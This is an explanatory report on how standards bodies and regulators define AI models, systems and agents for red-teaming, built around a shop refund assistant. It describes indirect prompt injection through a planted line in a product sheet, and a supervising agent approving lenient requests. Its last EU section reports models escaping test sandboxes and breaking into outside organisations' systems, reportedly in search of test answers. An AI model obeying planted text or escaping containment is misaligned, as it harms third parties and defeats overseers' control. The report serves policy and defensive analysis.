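# How industry and standards groups define AI models, systems and agents for red teaming

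## Models, systems, agents and red teaming: the basic terms

Red teaming is adversarial testing in which people attack a product, by hand or with automated tools, to find its flaws before a real attacker or a customer does. The practice began in the military, moved into computer security, and has more recently become a common way to test products built on artificial intelligence (AI). A buyer who reads only that a product "was red-teamed" cannot tell what the testers attacked. They may have typed hostile questions into the bare model, tested the finished product with its filters and company documents, or attacked an agent that had permission to spend real money. Results from one of these tests may not hold for the others.

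Published documentation seldom makes clear what was tested. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected what developers had made public about 30 prominent AI agents. The developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's account of a product's tests and risks) that dealt with the agent itself and not just the model inside it. In a typical case, an outside firm ran a security test on HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build agents, but HubSpot gives neither the method nor the results.

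### One shop assistant, four configurations

Suppose an online shop wants software to answer its customers' questions. It could set up the assistant in any of four ways.

| Configuration | What the shop runs | Term | Something a red team might provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A model, reached through a developer's interface | AI model | An abusive or false answer |
| B | The model with instructions, a filter and document retrieval | AI system | A false promise about returns, or a leaked internal document |
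| C | The same, with a tool that issues refunds | AI agent | A refund to someone with no right to it |
| D | That agent, working with a second agent that approves refunds | Multi-agent system | A bad refund that carries an approval |

Each row is a different level of testing, defined by what is tested: the model alone, the system around it, the agent with its tools, or several agents together.

An AI model is the trained artefact, an architecture plus the numerical weights that training has adjusted, which turns inputs into outputs. In configuration A the shop's programmers send it text and get text back. It has no access to the shop's prices or policies. (The company that hosts the model may run filters of its own behind the interface, so even A is not always quite bare.)

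Configuration B is an AI system, meaning a model together with the software, data, instructions and safeguards that make it usable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same case to illustrate "system integration", in which a developer combines a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface to produce a chatbot. The filter is a safeguard, a term that also covers permission limits, monitors and approval steps added to reduce harm. In retrieval, the software looks up relevant passages, such as the returns policy, and puts them into the model's input along with the customer's question.

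Retrieval also lets an attacker reach the model through the documents the system reads. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model depart from its instructions. A customer can type it directly into the chat window. It is called indirect when it sits in a document, web page or email that the system reads. For example, a supplier's product sheet could contain a line in tiny print ordering the assistant to promise free returns. Testing configuration A could not reveal this weakness, because A reads no documents.

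In configuration C the same planted line can move money. The shop has added scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model produces a request to call the refund tool, the scaffolding carries out the call and returns the result to the model as new input, and this repeats until the task is done. That makes C an AI agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools. Some authors use stricter criteria. Bengio and colleagues reserve the word for systems that adaptively perform complex tasks with little or no human oversight. Staufer and colleagues included in their index only products that could reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and could adapt to new tasks. A refund assistant with one tool would probably not meet Staufer and colleagues' criteria. The official definitions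 conflict in similar ways.

Configuration D, a multi-agent system, consists of several AI agents that pass work or messages to one another. A second agent must approve each refund, but a trial in a real shop suggests caution about treating this as the safest of the four configurations. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a small office shop, then added a "CEO" agent to stop it giving stock away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO agent approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes the two agents' shared blind spots to their running on the same underlying model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US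 law bans such contracts. The figures come from one shop with a playful staff, so they may not apply elsewhere. Still, the trial is decent evidence that an approving agent is a weak check when it is a copy of the agent it supervises. Anthropic described the staff's tricks as red teaming, and their target was the whole arrangement of agents, tools and people.

A threat model describes what the testers were trying to do to the named configuration. It states who attacks, with what access, and what counts as harm. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, uses the example of a bank vault. A bank that fears burglars gives its testers lockpicks and rope, while a bank that fears a smooth talker gives them personnel files. A vault that passes the first test may still fail the second. The shop likewise chooses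 whether to test against a fraudster in the chat window or an outsider who plants text in a product sheet. One of CSET's examples has no attacker, only ordinary users who act on false legal advice from a chatbot. The shop's equivalent is an honest customer who gets the wrong deadline for returns.

### Part of a system, kind of system

A model is *part of* an AI system, while an agent is *a kind of* AI system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes chatbots, self-driving cars and AI agents as AI systems, which consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. Engineers often describe these products as a stack, with the model at the bottom, the system above it and the agent on top. Staufer and colleagues, for instance, write of scaffolding and orchestration "layers built on top" of models from the large AI companies. That is a fair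 picture of how the software fits together, but it misleads as a guide to the terms because it treats the two relations as one.

The two relations support different inferences. A part's safety or vulnerability does not automatically carry over to the whole. Sinha and colleagues point out that individually safe components can interact to make a vulnerable system, and that a secure system can contain insecure components if the right controls surround them. A test result for configuration A, good or bad, therefore may not hold for B. If A fails, for example, B's filter may still catch the output.

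A rule that applies to all systems also applies to agents, because an agent is a kind of system. If a contract obliges the vendor to red-team "the AI system", the obligation therefore covers configuration C. But results from testing B don't automatically apply to C, even though both are systems, because the tests on B didn't include the refund tool.

Adding a tool in C changes what failures in the rest of the system can cause, so checking the new tool alone is not enough, even if B has passed its tests. A sentence that the filter in B could harmlessly let through may trigger a payment in C. This is easy to miss if "system" is treated only as a layer below "agent", because system testing then looks finished once B has passed. The part-of relation applies again in D, where each agent is part of something larger. If the shop uses the same model throughout, the claim "we red-teamed the model"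 is true of all four configurations, though it describes a test of A alone.

### From war games to prompts

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red for the enemy. In the United States, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran Cold War simulations for the government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to as early as the 1960s. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Defense set up standing red-team units, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans, so the military term covered this practice as well as playing the enemy.

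Computer security mainly adopted the first of these. Majumdar and colleagues credit the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, with pioneering the approach in the 1980s, when independent evaluators simulated attacks on classified systems. The Forge's *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming* quotes a correspondingly narrow definition from cybersecurity, in which a red team is a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's defences.

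AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" from security and applied it to a different activity. In August 2023, the White House co-hosted a public competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people tested eight large language models. The challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem, or to reveal a fake credit card number. Two months later, Jessica Ji of CSET observed in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023) that a red-teamer in cybersecurity tries to break in as a real attacker would, whereas the contestants had mostly typed prompts, which some experts thought was closer to stress testing. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had already acknowledged, in its system card for GPT-4, that the term had come to cover work that "stress-testing" or "boundary-testing"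 might describe better.

Ji's complaint also concerned what gets tested, since prompting alone leaves out theft of the model, poisoned training data, and data leaks through a connected plugin. Ji warned that, without a common definition, any law requiring red teaming could be interpreted in widely different ways, and that a red-teamed model is not necessarily both safe and secure. Six days after the article appeared, President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, put the wider meaning into US government policy with a definition that named "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws to look for.

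CSET returned to DEF CON the next year, and its *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for adversarial testing by prompt. It insisted that neither this testing nor traditional cyber red teaming can replace the other. At a CSET workshop that December, most participants agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, but some practitioners think the term now covers safety tests in which nobody plays an adversary (CSET, 2025). The interviews in *Organization Matters* (2025) show a similar split. Testers at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks aimed at technical risks, while several other participants stressed finding harmful content before users do.

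Sinha and colleagues think the older meaning should be restored, and call adversary emulation the defining feature of red teaming. Their best evidence is a comparison of 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers reported attacking an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a target or exploiting its conventional software. If practice resembles the literature, either kind of team would leave part of configuration C untested. Majumdar and colleagues want to go back further, to the practice of challenging plans, and argue that testing a finished product comes too late for that.

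The wider usage looks too settled to reverse, and it does cover real harms. The customer with the wrong deadline loses money even though nobody attacked anything. But the two meanings lead testers to test different things. A tester emulating a fraudster goes straight for the refund tool, while one looking for offensive output could spend a week on the same assistant and never request a refund.

### What red teaming is not

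People also confuse red teaming with other kinds of test, such as benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues define a benchmark as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. For example, the shop might put the same 500 customer questions to two assistants and compare their scores. A red team adapts each attempt to the last answer, so it can find failures that a question list doesn't cover, but its results are harder to compare. However, some of the red-teaming tools that CSET surveyed, such as NVIDIA's Garak, run a ready-made set of attack prompts and may report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion of success. A company that runs such a tool once has in effect run a benchmark, but may in good faith call it red teaming.

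Penetration testing is the practice closest to red teaming. Authorised experts simulate cyberattacks on a computer system, network or application to find weaknesses and fix them. At the shop, they would try to break into the server that stores refund records, and might never interact with the assistant. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* distinguishes red teaming as starting with a model of an adversary and mapping vulnerabilities from that adversary's point of view. A cyber red team may also use phishing or walk into the building if its imagined attacker would. In practice the boundary between the two is not strict, and a penetration test like the one on HubSpot's Breeze may or may not have covered the AI.

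An audit checks whether an organisation or system conforms to a standard, policy or procedure. An auditor could confirm that the shop logs every refund and requires approval above a set amount without trying to cheat the assistant. An audit can find conformity, but red teaming has no equivalent verdict because it can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. For this reason, CSET calls red-teaming results a snapshot under specific conditions. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) also warns against treating red teaming as a seal of approval.

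A buyer can reasonably ask for a description of the test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes questions for any exercise, starting with which artefact is being evaluated and which threat model the exercise probes. In *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, presented at DEF CON in 2026, Ji and Shea-Blymyer report interviews with 17 practitioners, who agreed that a report should give the threat model, the method, the harms that testing elicited and information that helps someone fix them. Reporting is still inconsistent, however, and Ji and Shea-Blymyer consider the problem especially pressing for agents.

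## The OECD and the EU AI Act

Many official definitions of an AI system are based on the one in the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The European Union used most of that wording in Article 3(1) of its 2024 AI Act. Neither text defines an AI agent. The OECD has since studied how others define one, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, holds that the Act's existing categories are enough. Those categories cover agents, but they leave much of the testing of agents voluntary for developers.

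### The OECD definition, element by element

The definition has seven elements: objectives, input, inference, outputs, influence on an environment, autonomy and adaptiveness. The shop's refund assistant (configuration C in the previous section) shows what each one covers.

The objectives may be "explicit or implicit". The shop writes explicit objectives, such as answering questions about orders, into the assistant's instructions. Implicit ones can come from training. For example, a model rewarded in training for pleasing answers may tend to give customers what they want, though the shop never wrote that into the instructions.

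The definition counts anything the system receives as input, without distinguishing a customer's message from a sentence hidden in a supplier's product sheet. Language models don't reliably distinguish them either, which is why indirect prompt injection works.

The system "infers" from its input how to produce outputs. Inference separates AI from software that only follows rules a programmer wrote in advance, such as a web form that rejects every return after 30 days. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) accordingly note that not every program or automated decision-making system meets the definition.

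The listed outputs are "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The list omits actions, but it is only illustrative, so a refund still fits. The model's request to call the refund tool is an output that leads to a change in the customer's bank balance. The chatbot in configuration B also fits, because a false promise about returns can lead a customer to post back a pair of shoes. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish B from C, which is the distinction that matters most to a red team.

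The OECD covers autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as ways in which AI systems differ. The EU moved both into the definition itself, which covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. Autonomy has no such qualifier, so the natural reading is that a system needs at least a little of it. This difference will rarely decide whether a product built on a language model counts as an AI system.

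The two texts also don't specify where one system ends and the next begins. The shop's assistant relies on a payment service, an order database and a model that runs on another company's servers. A red team therefore has to settle separately which of these it may attack.

### Eighteen definitions of an agent

In their working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto of the OECD compare existing definitions of an agent by mapping each one's features to the same seven elements. PPC Land, a marketing news site that covered the paper, reports that all 18 sources name objectives and outputs, and that the outputs are usually actions. Most also name autonomy. Adaptiveness and influence on the environment come up often, inference is often only implied, and just four sources mention data or input.

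The low count for input probably means that authors take it for granted, since an agent that received nothing could do nothing. The omission is still awkward for security, because a tester who planned an exercise from these definitions would consider the agent's goals and abilities but could easily forget to list what it reads. The planted line in the product sheet enters as input, which 14 of the 18 sources leave out.

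The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, which a thermostat has. Agency involves forming goals independently, reasoning over long periods and adapting a strategy. The paper then describes four degrees of autonomy of action, which the shop could apply to refunds as follows.

| Action autonomy | What the system does | At the shop |
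|---|---|---|
| None | Recommends an action; a person decides whether to take it | Staff read the advice and issue the refund themselves |
| Low | Acts only if a person approves | The refund waits for a click |
| Medium | Acts unless a person stops it | The refund goes out in an hour unless someone cancels it |
| High | Acts without human involvement | The refund goes out at once |

A system in the first row takes no actions, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here. The other three rows can describe the same software with one setting changed, but a red team would attack them differently. If a person must approve each refund, the testers can try to make the assistant write a misleading summary for that person. If refunds go out at once, only filters and permission limits can stop the planted line from triggering one. A good result with approval switched on is therefore weak evidence of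 how the same agent would perform with approval switched off.

The paper concludes that the terms "AI agents" and "agentic AI" are not interchangeable. The OECD's summary of the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an AI agent as a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them somewhat independently, using tools when its goal requires them. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several co-ordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision. Configuration C is an AI agent. Configuration D has several agents, but approving one refund is hardly a complex objective pursued over a long period, so it is a borderline case of agentic AI.

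The distinction is useful, but it has little authority outside the paper. A working paper doesn't amend the OECD Recommendation, the word "generally" implies that usage varies, and the two terms are synonyms in a US definition. If a vendor says it has red-teamed its "agentic AI", a buyer should still ask whether the test included messages between agents.

### Two regulated objects

The EU AI Act attaches legal duties to AI systems, defined in Article 3(1), and to general-purpose AI models, which Article 3(63) defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A narrower model, such as one that only sorts product photos, comes under the Act only as part of a system.

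The AI Act sets heavier duties for models with "systemic risk" and for "high-risk" systems. It presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Commission can give others the same label. High-risk systems serve as safety components in regulated products or are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. In both cases the main duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops the model or system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

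*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) regards the absence of a third category for agents as deliberate, since legislators chose a definition based on function so that they would not have to rewrite it each time AI architectures changed. The European Commission's help desk answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives a more practical reason for caution: people use "AI agent" for different kinds of artefact, and the boundary between agents and other AI is unclear and still changing. It concludes that the Act's definitions of a system and of a general-purpose model together cover agents.

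Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent is a system and not a model. They compare agents with each clause of the AI system definition in Article 3(1). "Varying levels of autonomy" covers the whole range from an agent that needs confirmation for every action to one that needs none. "Adaptiveness after deployment" covers memory and adjustment to feedback. Influence on an environment covers the use of tools to change things outside the software, which a model that only produces text cannot do. An agent meets every part of the definition, and it also plans, calls tools, carries out intermediate steps by itself, changes external states and adjusts to the results.

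An agent built on another company's general-purpose model therefore involves two regulated objects, the model and the system around it. These often have different providers, and each provider is responsible for the one it supplies.

This reading fits the part-whole relation in the previous section and seems the better one. The Commission's wording is looser, saying only that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and constitute a system. The looser wording is partly justified, because a developer may market a model trained to use tools as an "agent" before anyone has connected a tool to it. Nannini and colleagues would still class that product as a model. However, their paper is a legal analysis by consultants, standards experts and researchers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

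Using a model in an agent can also affect how the Commission classifies the model. The Commission says a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it considers whether to designate the model as one with systemic risk.

### Who has to test what

The Act's only explicit requirement for adversarial testing applies to models. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks. Annex XI lists the technical documentation they must keep, including a description of internal or external adversarial testing. It gives red teaming as an example of such testing, but the Act doesn't define the term.

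A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail and lists red teaming alongside other evaluation methods such as benchmarks and simulations. Signatories also commit to testing the model under conditions that match its expected use, with comparable scaffolding and tools, so a "model" evaluation under the Code may involve something close to an agent. But the required evaluations cover only large risks, chiefly help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

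High-risk systems come under different articles. Article 15 requires them to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, and to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. It mentions attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. Article 9 requires testing before release against metrics and thresholds the provider has set in advance, which is closer to benchmarking than to red teaming. A provider might well hire a red team to show that its system resists attack, but neither article requires this.

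| Object | Testing duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Evaluation, including adversarial testing (Article 55) | Model provider | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk system in a sensitive area, such as credit scoring | Testing against preset metrics (Article 9); robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | System provider | 2 December 2027 |
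| High-risk system in a regulated product | The same | System provider | 2 August 2028 |
| Other systems that talk to people | None specific; must disclose that they are AI (Article 50) | System provider | 2 August 2026 |

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending regulation postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, less than a week before the first original deadline. As a result, the Commission will be able to enforce a duty to red-team the most powerful models for more than a year before the corresponding duties for high-risk agents begin.

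### When one company supplies the model and another builds the agent

If the shop builds its refund assistant on a large developer's model, the developer red-teams the model for systemic risks. Persuading the assistant to refund a coat the customer never bought is not a systemic risk, so the developer has no duty under Article 55 to look for it. The shop has no duty to look for it either. Nannini and colleagues' survey of common agents includes one that answers customers and processes refunds, and the AI Act duty they list for it is transparency. The agent becomes high-risk only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions.

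Both companies can therefore comply with the Act's testing rules without anyone testing the refund tool by attacking it. Other laws may still apply, and the General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, covers the personal data in the orders. The shop also has strong commercial reasons to test. But no one can tell from a statement that the assistant "complies with the AI Act" whether it will give a fraudster money.

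If the shop has the same assistant decide which customers may pay in instalments, Article 15 would apply from December 2027, because judging creditworthiness is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the shop had bought a finished agent from a vendor that did not offer it for such uses, the shop would take on the provider's duties by changing the agent's purpose, as the draft guidelines on high-risk systems explain. It could then become legally responsible for the robustness of software it didn't write. The Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on how these responsibilities move along the supply chain.

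Vendors can't easily avoid the duties with a disclaimer. According to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, sees agents as having "mainly" elements of general-purpose AI systems, which can serve many purposes. Under the draft guidelines, such a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

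The draft guidelines partly answer where a system ends. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) reports that when several AI systems contribute to one decision, for example when agents supply data to a decision-making system, the guidelines classify the combination as a single system. A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk label by splitting an assistant into several smaller agents. Human approval doesn't remove the label either, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, because it changes neither the purpose nor the area of use. The OECD's four degrees of autonomy, though very important to a tester, thus don't affect whether Article 15 applies. The guidelines will not be binding even when final.

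A company that builds a system on another company's model depends on the model provider for the information it needs to test properly. According to the European Commission, providers must give system builders enough documentation to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. But the description of adversarial testing belongs in the file that providers keep for regulators, and Annex XII, which lists the minimum that builders must receive, does not include it. If a provider's testers find a way to make the model ignore its instructions, the builder may never learn of it unless the provider publishes the finding.

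Technical standards could close some of this gap for high-risk agents. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them, with a target of late 2026. Nannini and colleagues reason that the cybersecurity standard will have to address where an agent's permission limits are enforced. They prefer to enforce them outside the model, so that an attacker who manipulates the model can't also bypass the limits. In the shop's case, the payment software would refuse any refund above a set sum, whatever the model requested. They acknowledge inferring this from the Act's requirements, since most of the drafts were still confidential when they wrote. They also note that the security community's classifications of attacks on agents came too late for the drafts they saw.

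An agent can also change after the test. It may accumulate memories or adjust its behaviour to feedback, and at some point the change could amount to a "substantial modification", which the Act treats as grounds for a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They recommend that providers begin by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A red team would want the same list before deciding what to attack.

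When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission has since dealt with one narrow matter, disclosure. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the Commission's final guidelines require agents that may interact with people to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, including when several agents work together. On testing, the Commission has only issued a call for tenders that includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. Its help desk still describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

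### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of whether the Act covers what happens during a test. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a security test, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). On 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations.

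By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that breaches the Act could be fined up to 3% of its annual sales.

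The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work, and that it would be a stretch to call an escaped agent "put into service". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both remarks and adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

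Both sides would exempt a contained test, but they disagree about the escape. The Commission could argue that Hugging Face's servers count as "real-world conditions", and the exemption does not cover testing in those. But nobody planned to test a model there, and the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, as *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains.

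The Commission may have a stronger argument based on market placement. It told MLex (2026) that a developer's internal use of a model might already count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. The Commission's earlier *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. The argument is still uncertain because a test harness is not obviously a service. It would also matter whether OpenAI's two models were already on sale. Faegre Drinker describes only one of them as unreleased, while MLex describes both that way.

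Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case judgement does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks the law needs changing if the exemption covers escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" around an experimental agent that escapes.

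The dispute also shows a problem with the Act's two categories. An agent broke into Hugging Face, but the AI Office is pursuing the incident under the rules on models. Checking whether a model can hack is part of the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires. If Scannell is right, the Commission can require a developer to run and document such tests, but probably can't penalise it for running them in an insecure sandbox.

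## The United States: NIST and its centre for AI standards

The United States has no general federal AI law like the EU's, so its official definitions come mostly from presidential orders and voluntary guidance. Much of the guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST has published several definitions of AI red teaming and, since January 2026, a definition of an AI agent. These definitions appear in separate documents, and the document that first defined an agent does not mention red teaming.

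### A definition that outlived its order

The best-known US definition of AI red teaming comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, and adds that testers "often" work in a controlled environment and with the help of AI developers. According to the order, dedicated red teams usually do this work and "adopt adversarial methods" to find problems such as discriminatory outputs or ways to misuse the system.

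Naming an AI system as the target barely narrows what to test, because the order defines the term to include any software, hardware, application or tool "that operates in whole or in part using AI". All four of the shop's configurations qualify, and so does its entire website once the assistant is on it. The order defines a model separately, as a component of an information system that produces outputs from inputs. But a model behind a developer's interface is also software that runs on AI, so a test of configuration A could count as red teaming "an AI system". The order itself used the term red teaming for tests of models when it required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government.

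The word "often" makes both the controlled environment and the developer's help optional. A researcher who attacks the live assistant without telling the shop is still red teaming under this definition.

Readers of the order disagreed about whether its definition of red teaming requires adversarial methods. Carnegie Mellon University (2024), in a paper from a workshop on NIST's planned guidelines, paraphrased the definition as a testing effort "using adversarial methods". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy concluded that the definition doesn't necessarily require adversarial attacks and is broader than the usual meaning in security. The wording supports the Center, since the order says that red teaming is "most often" done by teams using adversarial methods. At the Carnegie Mellon workshop, Professor Hoda Heidari argued that the order left open what a red-teaming exercise involves.

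President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Its replacement, issued a few days later, defined only "artificial intelligence", according to the text that CounselStack reproduces. By then NIST had copied the revoked order's definitions of a model, a system and red teaming into the glossary of *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which has the publication number SP 800-218A. NIST had also issued that publication under its own statutory duties on information security, and it stayed in place after the order was revoked. NIST's online glossary still gives the order's definition of *artificial intelligence red-teaming* and cites SP 800-218A as its source.

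However, NIST kept only the opening sentence of the definition, which mentions neither adversarial methods nor examples of harm, so an organised set of ordinary questions would satisfy it. Because SP 800-218A covers only cybersecurity risks, it makes sense that the definition omits discriminatory outputs, but its omission of the adversary is harder to explain.

The recommendations in SP 800-218A also use the term differently from its glossary. They cover the development of models, including their integration into other software, but not deployment or operation. One lists red teaming among forms of code testing for AI *models*, alongside penetration testing and "adversarial testing", without explaining how these differ. Another advises retesting a model when its developer retrains it or adds data sources. Adding a refund tool involves neither, so a company could follow that advice and still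 not retest when configuration B becomes C.

Booth and colleagues suggest that the model's maker, the system's builder and the company buying the system agree on which of them carries out each practice. Such an agreement could make one of them responsible for attacking the refund tool, a task the EU's testing rules assign to nobody.

### Red teaming as public feedback

NIST AI 600-1, the generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), appeared the same month as SP 800-218A but treats red teaming more broadly. It classes red teaming as "structured public feedback", together with focus groups and field tests. The red team can be members of the public, subject experts, a mix of the two, or people working with a generative AI tool. For the shop, ordinary customers might ask about returns in their own words while a fraud investigator tries to get refunds.

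The document describes red teaming in two ways. In a list of feedback methods, it says red teaming probes "an AI system" for flaws such as "inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs". The executive order's examples did not include "inaccurate", and adding it covers the case of an honest customer who is given the wrong deadline for returns. A page later, the document describes red teaming as looking for adverse behaviour in a generative AI "model or system", working out how it could occur, and stress-testing safeguards. The first description names "system developers" as collaborators, while the second names "AI developers building AI models". In the shop example these are two different companies, and only the shop can give testers access to its order database.

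NIST AI 600-1 distinguishes the levels at which risks arise, but it puts models and systems together at one level, and particular uses and the wider "ecosystem" at others. It therefore does not separate configuration A from configuration B. It is more helpful on the limits of testing, warning that laboratory results may not hold in real conditions and that attempts to jailbreak a model may not systematically assess its reliability.

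A later glossary, in NIST's AI 700-2, calls red teaming a "testing level", meaning a kind of test rather than the thing tested. Red teaming checks whether *applications* keep to their guardrails under adversarial prompting or stress testing by people. Another level, "model testing", gives an AI application a fixed set of prompts, so it is closer to benchmarking a finished product than to testing a bare model.

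| Source | What the testers test | Is an adversary part of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | An AI system | Usually |
| SP 800-218A, glossary | An AI system | Not mentioned |
| NIST AI 600-1, list of methods | An AI system | Not mentioned |
| NIST AI 600-1, longer description | A generative AI model or system | Not mentioned, but testers stress-test safeguards |
| NIST AI 700-2 | An application with guardrails | Adversarial prompting or stress testing |

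A vendor that reports red teaming "as NIST defines it" therefore tells a buyer almost nothing about what it tested. The vendor would do better to cite the specific NIST document and state which configuration it tested.

### CAISI's definition of an agent

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents. According to its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, an AI agent system consists of "at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software" that gives the model "tools to take a range of discretionary actions".

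The word "generative" in CAISI's definition of an agent excludes older kinds of automation. If the shop had a program that forecast demand with machine learning and reordered stock by itself, the EU would probably class it as an AI system, but it would not be an agent under CAISI's definition.

The scaffolding clause rules out configuration A, so a bare model isn't an agent here. Nannini and colleagues read EU law as excluding bare models too. The clause also reflects the purpose of the consultation. According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, CAISI wanted to know about risks that arise from combining a model's outputs with the functions of other software.

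"Discretionary" presumably means the model has some choice. A program that always emails the model's summary to a manager takes an action, but the programmer chose it in advance. The refund assistant chooses whether to pay and how much. Whether a single refund tool gives it "a range" of actions is debatable, because the request sets no minimum, unlike Staufer and colleagues' index, which sets a minimum of three tool calls. If the assistant could also cancel orders, it would clearly have a range of actions.

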